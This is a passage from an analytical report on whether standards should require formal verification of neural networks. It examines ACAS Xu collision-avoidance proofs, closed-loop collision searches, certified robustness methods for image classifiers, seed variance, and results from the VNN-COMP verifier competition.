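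Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. The intruder is behind the ownship, to the right, and flying almost parallel to it:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

The lowest score must then belong to either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". In other words, with so much time left, the system should either continue its gentle turn or stop turning.

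| Property | Situation | Required output | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear" at most 1500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| 2 | As for property 1 | "Clear" not the worst option | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, slower, same direction | Not "clear" | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
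| 5 | Near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out | n/a |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear" | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Far-away intruder | "Clear" | Proved | 5.5 hours |

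Of the 36 refutations, 35 concern property 2. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour that violated it later turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may go on doing so even when the intruder is far away. The verifier's results were correct, but the property was wrong. Supporters of a mandate can reasonably count this as a benefit, since the engineers learned something about what they wanted. However, if conformity had depended on property 2, the manufacturer would have had a strong incentive to decide that the failures were acceptable, and someone else would have had to check that decision.

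The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a real fault that simulations had already shown, in which the network disagreed with the table. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. They also warn that Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They monitored the rounding error and reset the calculation when it grew too large, but this does not guarantee soundness, so even the results marked "proved" could be wrong because of rounding.

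Newer verifiers work under much tighter time limits. An annual competition still uses the ten properties, testing properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the rest on one each, which makes 186 problems. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), each verifier now gets 116 seconds per problem, which keeps the whole set within six hours. Reluplex needed 50 hours for property 6 alone. The time limit does not show how many problems the verifiers solve, but if they solve most of them, computing time is no longer much of an argument against requiring proofs about single decisions of networks this small.

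Choosing which properties to verify is harder. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues checked the ten properties on the lookup tables themselves in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed for some previous advisories, and they conclude that several properties verified on the networks do not hold for the reference system. This conclusion seems too strong. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, but their diagrams store only the winning advisory, so they must have checked a different version of both. Katz and colleagues tried properties 5 and 7 only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and in that case both hold in the tables too.

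But the failure of property 5 should worry anyone drafting a standard. The property requires a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. In the tables, it fails when the previous advisory was "weak right" or "strong right". Because the property sounds like a sensible general rule, a committee might copy it without the restriction to one network, and so require something that the original design does not do.

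### Closed-loop verification

Each of the ten properties covers a single run of one network. In flight, the aircraft turns in response to an advisory, the turn changes the inputs, and a second later a network, possibly a different one, produces the next advisory. Closed-loop verification covers this cycle, so it needs both the networks and a model of how the aircraft move. Three years after Reluplex, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported that a proof that no collision can happen was still missing.

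Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for an unsafe encounter. They assumed conditions that favor the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It is unsafe if it leads to a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

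They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations and keep only the ones in which they would really have issued the advisory in question.
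4. Repeat until no situations remain, in which case the group is safe, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be at the start of an encounter, in which case the system can cause a collision.

The third step would never finish if it had to cover infinitely many inputs, so Bak and Tran rounded the inputs before they reached a network. Rounding also lets the method work for any type or size of network, because it only runs the network and never analyses its layers. But the rounded system differs slightly from the original, so after finding collisions, they replayed them on the original networks without rounding.

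The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the ownship is slow and the intruder fast. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship cannot get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an additional "do not turn" advisory might fix this. A second encounter worries them more. The intruder comes from behind, and the ownship is already moving out of its path when the system orders a turn that takes it back in.

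A third encounter has a more specific likely cause. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The angle to the intruder then jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in a simpler set of networks, and propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which do not jump. An engineer could make that change without a proof, but finding the likely problem took a concrete counterexample.

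Testing could have found some of these collisions. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so a tester would need about 14 batches to find one. Even at equal altitude, 150 million random encounters produced no collision with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

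Earlier simulations of the prototype had recorded near mid-air collisions, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But the simulations included sensor noise and imperfect manoeuvres, so nobody could tell whether the system itself had caused them. Engineers judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of collisions, and a system can do that while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The closed-loop search is better at revealing these.

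### Why proofs about single decisions did not exclude the collisions

Most of the ten properties do not apply to the collisions. In every collision that random testing found at equal altitude, the ownship flew at no more than 452 feet per second and the intruder at 928 or more. Properties 1 to 4 apply only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and property 5 only when the intruder flies at 400 or less. Properties 7 to 10 concern networks that the system does not use when the aircraft stay at the same altitude. That leaves property 6, which applies to a narrow range of headings and requires the network to output "clear of conflict".

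Even where a property applies, it may apply too late to prevent a collision. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship sideways by about 22 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network outputs. Property 3 is a reasonable check for absurd advice, but whether a network satisfies it does not affect whether the aircraft collide.

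If a standard had required manufacturers to prove the ten properties, the prototype would have failed on properties 2 and 8, which are unrelated to these collisions. The manufacturer could then have repaired the networks. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a way to modify networks to satisfy given constraints, and it worked on all 36 ACAS Xu networks that had violated a constraint. If the repair changed the networks' outputs only where they broke a property, the system would have met the standard but still had the equal-altitude collisions found in the random tests.

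The word "safe" makes matters worse. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* describes the other nine networks as already "safe", meaning that they satisfy the properties. Dolcetti and colleagues likewise define a prediction as safe if it does not violate a given specification, and cite these networks as their example. Specialists understand this usage, but a buyer who reads that a collision-avoidance network is "safe" will probably think it prevents collisions. The word may not have misled anyone, since the networks were a research prototype.

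### A better property and what it costs

Supporters of a mandate can reasonably reply that the standard should require a better property. A property of single decisions *can* guarantee that a system never collides, provided that engineers derive it from a proof about the system's motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general method for deriving such properties. The method starts from a control envelope, a set of rules about which actions are allowed in each situation, together with a proof that a vehicle which obeys the rules never crashes. The property derived from the envelope is that the network chooses an allowed action in every situation the proof covers. If a verifier proves that the network has this property, then the whole system is safe for an unlimited time.

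Their running example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. Suppose the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, the rear car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and its controller decides once a second. With full braking, the rear car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing the gap. If it coasts for a second first, it needs 60. The envelope therefore allows coasting only if the gap is more than 60 metres, and between 40 and 60 the controller must brake at least a little. As long as every decision leaves enough room to brake at the next one, the car never hits the one in front, however long the journey. The property "at a closing speed of 20 and a gap of 40 to 60 metres, brake enough to keep a safe gap" has the same form as property 3, but it applies while there is still time to act.

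The braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but efficient verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues had to build a tool that divides such a problem into linear pieces. They also needed the envelope and its proof, which for aircraft they could take from existing research. On a network version of vertical collision avoidance, they proved safety for some scenarios and, in others, found every region in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Engineers could use a map of those regions to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

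Earlier closed-loop proofs covered simplified systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, and verified both. Bak and Tran report that analyzing the horizontal system took 227 hours of processor time, even though both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. Their method proved the larger prototype networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute. The collisions occur at other speeds, so they don't contradict that proof.

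They also proved that the rounded system is safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flies at any speed the system is designed for. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, which is faster than airliners cruise, so hardly any unmanned aircraft would benefit. When they extended the range down to 950 feet per second, the original networks produced another collision.

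The result also has two technical limits. First, it applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. Second, Bak and Tran check for collisions only at whole seconds, but two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. They say known methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the tracked sets of positions.

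Deciding what to assume is the harder part. As Bak and Tran acknowledge, no system can guarantee safety against an intruder that is faster than the ownship and deliberately tries to hit it, so a standard that required "no collisions" without conditions would be impossible to meet. A committee would have to state how sharply intruders may turn, how late an operator may react and how wrong the sensors may be. Allowing more of any of these would add cases to the proof. A proof that relied on assumptions as favorable as Bak and Tran's would leave out much of what happens in real airspace.

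### Keeping the table as a safety net

Some engineers use the original table as the specification instead of writing a new one. In a design called a safety net, a second, smaller table stores the correct advisory for every situation the network gets wrong. The program checks this smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The design would work even with a poor network, though the second table would have to be larger.

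Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks on every entry of the original tables, which amounts to a proof because the number of entries is finite. The horizontal networks were right on 99.65 per cent of entries on average and the vertical ones on 97.77 per cent. Including the small tables, the horizontal system takes up 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 222.83 MiB. Training took 77 and 269 hours respectively on one workstation.

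The guarantee covers only the entries of the table. In flight, the program rounds each situation to the nearest entry, whereas the original implementations interpolate between entries, according to Christensen and colleagues. They describe an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu, by Damour and colleagues, which used verifiers to prove agreement over continuous regions, but only at equal altitude and for one pair of speeds. The full ACAS Xu would also have about 1.2 billion situations for each network, compared with 53,792 for HorizontalCAS. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a real product.

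If the table's advice would turn the ownship back into an intruder's path, the safety net will give the same advice. It is unclear whether the collisions Bak and Tran found come from the table or from the networks' errors in copying it. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the prototype networks with ACAS Xu tables and found that they agreed on 92 to 99 per cent of situations in which the table advises "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those in which it advises a turn. That makes copying errors a plausible cause. However, a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a disagreement in these figures. The networks may also have learned from different tables, because they have nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and the tables in the comparison have ten.

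Boniol and colleagues also question whether the system needs networks. Their decision diagrams store the advisories exactly, by merging the parts of the table that repeat, and reduce each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Together they need about 12 MB, which is more than the networks need but much less than the flight computer's 512 MB. Checking a property is also simpler on a diagram than on a network, because the program only has to test whether any entry violates it. A mandate for proof might well have led a manufacturer to choose this design, and for encounters with a single intruder that would probably have been an improvement. With several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine the advisories' scores, which the networks provide but the diagrams leave out.

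## Image classifiers with certified robustness

A single colour value in an image has no meaning that a property could refer to, unlike the distances and speeds that ACAS Xu takes as input. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness for image classifiers. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee of local robustness that is either deterministic or holds with a stated probability.

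### What a radius covers

Write x₀ for an image, y₀ for its correct label and fⱼ(x) for the score that the network gives to class j. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use this definition of local robustness at x₀:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the highest of the scores fⱼ(x) is the one for y₀

The norm ‖x − x₀‖ measures the size of the change, and the radius ε is the limit on it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps.

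Many researchers test their methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. A typical ℓ∞ radius there is 2/255, which lets every colour value move up or down by two steps, a change hardly anyone would notice. A typical ℓ2 radius is 36/255. This lets one value move by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a step each, so it implies an ℓ∞ guarantee of only 0.65/255. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a general rule for such conversions and warn that a mismatch between the certified norm and the attacker's can create a false sense of security. If a standard demanded "a certified radius of 0.14" without naming the norm, manufacturers could choose whichever norm made the requirement easier to meet.

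Most of the failures that safety engineers fear lie outside these radii. If sunlight raises every colour value by three steps, or about 1 per cent, the new image is outside an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. So is the altered image of a traffic light that Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network misread after one pixel was turned green. Fog and snow change an image far more than this, and an unfamiliar scene is not a small change to any image in the test set. If someone has labelled a lorry as a bus, a successful proof guarantees that the network will call it a bus. And if a network misses a pedestrian, no proof about small changes will reveal the error, because the network may miss the pedestrian in all the altered images too.

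### Bound-based certified training

Certified training produces networks that verifiers can handle more cheaply. The leading deterministic methods in Kaulen and colleagues' comparison use interval bounds, like those in the toy example, during training itself:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for a few rounds, if at all.
2. Put a box around each training image that contains every image within a small radius, and push the box through the network layer by layer.
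3. Use the resulting bounds to calculate the worst case, meaning how far the correct class could fall behind each of the others.
4. Adjust the weights to improve the worst case, usually while also improving the answer on the original image or on an attacked version of it.
5. Repeat, increasing the radius gradually from zero to its final value.
6. Run a complete verifier on the test images.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

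Training helps because two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in how easy they are to bound. For example, y = ReLU(x) and y = 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x) always give the same output, but if x lies between 1 and 1.2, interval bounds put the first between 1 and 1.2 and the second between 0.6 and 1.6. Certified training favours weights like those of the first network, but it also steers the network away from hard-to-bound functions that would classify more images correctly.

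### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts the guarantee on a procedure built around a network:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most frequent answer. The procedure up to this point is called the smoothed classifier.
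4. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the probability of that answer, at a chosen level of confidence.
5. If p is above 1/2, certify the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Changing the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and if r is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the probability of the winning answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Even if 100,000 copies all give the same answer, that shows with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p is at least about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

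The method works with any kind of network because it only needs to run it, but training usually has to include noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier results on CIFAR-10 for a variant with uniform noise and a radius of 0.5 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Certified accuracy was 69.8 per cent with noisy training images and 10.2 per cent without them, which is about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The paper's own method reaches 86.1 per cent, but it replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, and a guarantee about the approximation need not hold for the real network.

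Smoothing is also too slow for a car that has to identify an obstacle. The standard procedure runs the network up to 100,000 times per image, which takes about 110 seconds on one older graphics processor (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026, *RRISE*). Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the result of the vote in a single run, and its certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of the standard procedure's.

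But the shortcut's guarantee is weaker. It holds with high probability for new images drawn from the same distribution as those used to calibrate it, so it may fail in unfamiliar scenes. It also guarantees only that the smoothed classifier would keep its answer on an altered image. The product runs the second network, which might answer differently on that image. A standard that accepted "certified robustness" without specifying which program the certificate must cover could therefore accept a certificate for a program the product doesn't run.

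### The price in accuracy and computation

A third approach limits how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes. Suppose the sign of a two-class network's score, f(x), decides the class of image x, and the score cannot change by more than K times the distance between two images. Then every image within a radius of |f(x)|/K of x is guaranteed to get the same class. Calculating this radius takes almost no extra computation once the network has run. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

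The table's ℓ∞ results come from Kaulen and colleagues, and its ℓ2 results come from Hu and colleagues. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Tiny ImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Ordinary accuracy is the same network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Image set | Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
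|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Conventional networks passed 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about a decade ago. A manufacturer who switched to the certified network in the second row would therefore gain protection against changes of two steps, but would get at least 13 more wrong answers per hundred *unaltered* images. For a product that faces few attackers, the switch would probably reduce safety. The ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 are much better, though Hu and colleagues needed 512 million parameters and additional computer-generated training images to achieve them.

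The ℓ∞ figures are also somewhat inflated. Kaulen and colleagues chose training settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in the field that they call clearly problematic. When they chose the settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, the results were nearly always worse.

Supporters of a mandate expect it to bring in money for better tools, but research on bound-based training has not yet overcome the problem at larger radii. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues got 35.4 per cent certified accuracy from the basic 2019 interval method after tuning it properly, and 35.3 per cent from one of the newest methods. An earlier comparison, *CTBENCH* (2024), also found that much of the claimed advantage of recent methods disappeared when older ones were tuned with the same care. More money might still help, but it would have to pay for new ideas as well as more tuning.

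Checking the networks also takes a lot of computing time. For one of the leading methods at 2/255, the verifier averaged 52 seconds per image on a current data-centre processor, or about six days for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total for that method's networks from 1,585 to 227 hours and hardly changed which training settings performed best. But the choice of verifier can change the score considerably. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published network, a fast but incomplete verifier certified 50.1 per cent of the images, while an attack failed on 68.8 per cent. The true figure lies between the two, so a pass mark of 60 per cent would mean little unless the standard also specified the verifier and the time limit.

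### Stable answers that are wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They mainly object that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest image on which the network changes its answer, but the original answer may be wrong. They imagine a classifier that gives the same answer to every image, with a fixed probability of 0.75. Smoothing would certify this useless classifier on every image, with a radius of 0.67σ.

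Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but only a tester with labelled images can measure it. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacked image can also receive a certificate. However, if the attack changed the classifier's answer, it must have moved the image further than the certified radius, because within that radius the original image would have received the same answer. The certificate is therefore more informative than they suggest when someone knows how far an attacker can move an image, though usually nobody does.

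Choosing a large radius for extra safety can cause errors. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping each colour value within 0.4 of the original. A network with certified robustness mostly kept its original answer even though the right answer had changed, so in these cases the guarantee itself was harmful. On the 50 images that the researchers altered by hand, the network agreed with people only 12 per cent of the time. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that an algorithm used in earlier work to generate such images did not determine their labels correctly, but the 12 per cent figure comes from handmade images and human judgements.

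A committee would therefore have to find a radius large enough to matter but too small to change what the picture shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that some pairs of classes are easier to confuse in this way than others, so a single radius may not suit even one set of images.

Buyers also lack the information to choose between methods. Cullen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely compare how much computing different methods need, and that the annual verification competition leaves out smoothing and the score-limiting method that Hu and colleagues use. A radius of 2 means little to a buyer who doesn't know how far apart images of different classes usually are.

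They also want only trusted people to see certificates, since an attacker could use one to rule out places to look for a successful attack. This restriction is hard to reconcile with a conditional requirement, which relies on disclosure. Publishing the norm, the radius and the overall certified accuracy would probably reveal little, but displaying a radius for every image could help an attacker.

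### How people read guarantees

Cullen and colleagues also expect the word "guaranteed" to mislead users, who may then neglect other defences. They offer arguments for this but no measurements, and call for studies of how the presentation of certificates affects expectations. They accept the counterargument that any improvement in security is still an improvement, but think complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit, a claim that still needs evidence.

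Carreira and colleagues' interviews about verified password managers are closely related but concern a different product. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) measured how people respond to an AI that displays a confidence level with each answer. When the AI was overconfident, only 26 per cent of participants noticed. Participants in this group adopted its advice 70 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those shown accurate confidence levels. Their rate of misuse was also higher, at 41 per cent compared with 28 per cent.

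This supports the general worry that people take a machine's claims about its own reliability at face value. But a robustness certificate is true and easy to misunderstand, so a clear explanation might fix the problem, which it would not do for an overconfident AI's false claims. *Trust in AI* (2022) suggests why explaining may be hard. On a five-point scale, it gives some proof-backed certificates 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for both relevance and how well laypeople understand them. These are the paper's own illustrative ratings, not survey results.

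### Training seeds and pass marks

A training program uses random numbers, for example to set a network's initial weights, and a number called the seed determines them. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, reported how much the seed can affect robustness proofs. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each one at 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then gave a leading verifier up to five minutes for each of 100 test images. They did the same with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, stopping at 84 per cent accuracy.

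| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but the most and least robust networks differed in robustness by as much as 83 points.

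Le and Cao conclude that published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing, since the 11 papers they surveyed reported gains of at most 9.85 points and no confidence intervals. This conclusion goes too far, because they used ordinary training for their networks, while most of those papers are about special ways to make networks certifiable. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their certified training on CIFAR-10 with three seeds for each setting and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. Three seeds are few, but the contrast with Le and Cao's results suggests that certified training removes most of the variation. It also allows far larger radii, with 94 per cent certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.3.

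For ordinary networks, though, the study's results are a serious problem for any standard with a pass mark. Suppose the standard required proofs for 55 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.007, and half of all training runs reached that level. A manufacturer could train ten networks, submit the best, and have a 99.9 per cent chance of passing without improving the design. A small change in the required radius would also matter more than most engineering work, since the average share of test images with proofs falls from 82 to 22 per cent as the radius rises from 0.006 to 0.008.

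Submitting the best of ten networks can be legitimate, because the proofs apply to the network that the manufacturer sells, and a more robust network is better however the manufacturer found it. But its advantage may not carry over to other images. Le and Cao split their test images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966, so the networks with higher scores really were more robust. For Mars, it fell as low as 0.311. With only 50 images in each half, chance alone can move a score by about 7 points, which is more than the usual difference between the Mars networks, so the weak correlation may be due more to the small sample than to the networks.

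An assessor could deal with most of this by choosing the test images after the manufacturer has fixed the weights, and by using many more than 100. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the proofs after every retraining, because a result for one network is little evidence about the next one from the same program. And the standard should count only correct answers, because Le and Cao's formal definition does not require answers to be correct, and the Mars networks are wrong about 16 per cent of the time.

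### Rotation, brightness and other meaningful changes

Supporters can reply that proofs can cover more than tiny changes in separate colour values. For example, the property could be that the answer stays the same when the whole image becomes up to 10 per cent brighter or darker. This moves every colour value by up to 25 steps, far beyond the usual radius, but a single number b describes the change. If we add a layer that takes in b and adds it to every value of the image, we get a network with one input, like the toy network. A verifier can then split the range of b and bound the output on each piece. Rotation is harder because each colour value depends on the angle in a complicated way, but a tool can still split the range of angles and bound every colour value on each piece.

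However, testing also works well when so few numbers describe the change. Brightness in an ordinary digital image moves in whole steps, so a change of up to 25 steps either way gives 51 images, and a tester can run all of them. Proof has a greater advantage when changes combine. With 100 settings each for brightness, contrast, rotation, blur and horizontal shift, every starting image has 10 billion combinations, and some changes can also take values between the settings. Combining changes also means that the verifier needs more computation to split the range of changes into pieces, so proof is most useful where the bounds are tight enough to cover large pieces at once.

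Proof has a clearer advantage against deliberate attacks. Cullen and colleagues describe a long cycle in which researchers defended networks against known attacks and others broke those defences with new ones. A proof ends this cycle for all attacks within its radius, including those not yet invented. *CTBENCH* also mentions that certified training could improve performance on data unlike the training set. If that holds up, the training could be useful even to a manufacturer who doesn't need the certificate.

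Most certification work on perception still concerns classifiers and norm-bounded changes. Park and colleagues note that others have extended smoothing to image transformations, and Hu and colleagues cite certification methods for medical image segmentation and for systems that combine several sensors. But Cullen and colleagues consider certification research projects to be at a low level of technology readiness. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the best ImageNet result is 41 per cent of images certified against changes too small to see.

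A proof covering weather would require a formula that turns a clear image into every relevant foggy or snowy one, and it would apply to real weather only as far as the formula is accurate. If the network finds a pedestrian in an image, a proof can show that it still does so after specified changes. The manufacturer needs labelled test data to find the images in which the network misses the pedestrian even before those changes.

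## Verification tools: progress and wrong answers

If a standard required formal verification, manufacturers would need verifiers that can prove or disprove properties of real products, and everyone who relied on the proofs would need them to be correct. Much of the public evidence on whether verifiers meet these needs comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which researchers have held every year since 2020.

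### What the tools can settle

A VNN-COMP benchmark is a set of questions, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, the participants vote on which count towards the main ranking, and the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for giving no answer, and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right.

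*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, received credit for 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main ranking. It uses the same bounding and splitting as the proof worked by hand, but handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

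| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
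| Traffic signs | Binary (weights of ±1) | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs | Convolutional (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Small networks with a few physical inputs are now easy to verify. Three tools answered each of the 186 ACAS Xu questions in under two minutes, including those on property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. But no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. The transformers tested belong to the same family as today's language models but are tiny.

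Network size is also a poor guide to the strength of a proof. Some of the VGG16 questions concern changes to a single pixel. In a benchmark about cameras on indoor robots, the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but those properties only cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A mandate for proofs about cameras would currently produce mostly proofs about changes this small.

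### Progress without a mandate

According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and the properties became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. VGG16, added in 2022, has over 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network and was still the largest network in 2026, so the growth since 2022 has been in variety. The competition has added transformers, image generators and networks that help run power grids, and went from 20 benchmarks in 2024 to 30 in 2026.

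No standard required any of this, which counts against the claim that tools need a mandate to improve. Research agencies, including the US Air Force, the US Navy, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, paid for much of it. However, some of the demand came from people who expect to need regulators' approval. Collins Aerospace proposed the benchmark on aircraft parts, and explained that makers of safety-critical aircraft functions have to use high-assurance methods to satisfy certification authorities. The prospect of a requirement in one industry may therefore have encouraged some of the progress, as a mandate might.

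Building a verifier also takes less work than it used to. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months by having an AI programming assistant write the code. It received credit for 3,108 questions and no penalties in the main ranking. Bak has worked on verifiers for years, so other people might need longer. Still, if two people can build a competitive tool in two months, it is hard to argue that such tools could be funded only through a mandate.

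Supporters of a mandate have a better reply, that academic benchmarks differ from what industry needs. The benchmark descriptions include three cases in which the tools verified a simplified version of the network people would want to use. One team wanted to verify a database index made of several networks, but the tools could not handle the step that chooses between them, so the team trained a single larger network instead. Another team replaced most of an object detector with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The transformer benchmark uses fewer layers and replaces one type of layer with another that is easier to verify.

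The benchmarks are also a selected sample. Designers often leave out questions that are too easy, and tool developers vote on which benchmarks count, so solving 94 per cent of the questions does not mean that a manufacturer could prove 94 per cent of what it wanted to prove.

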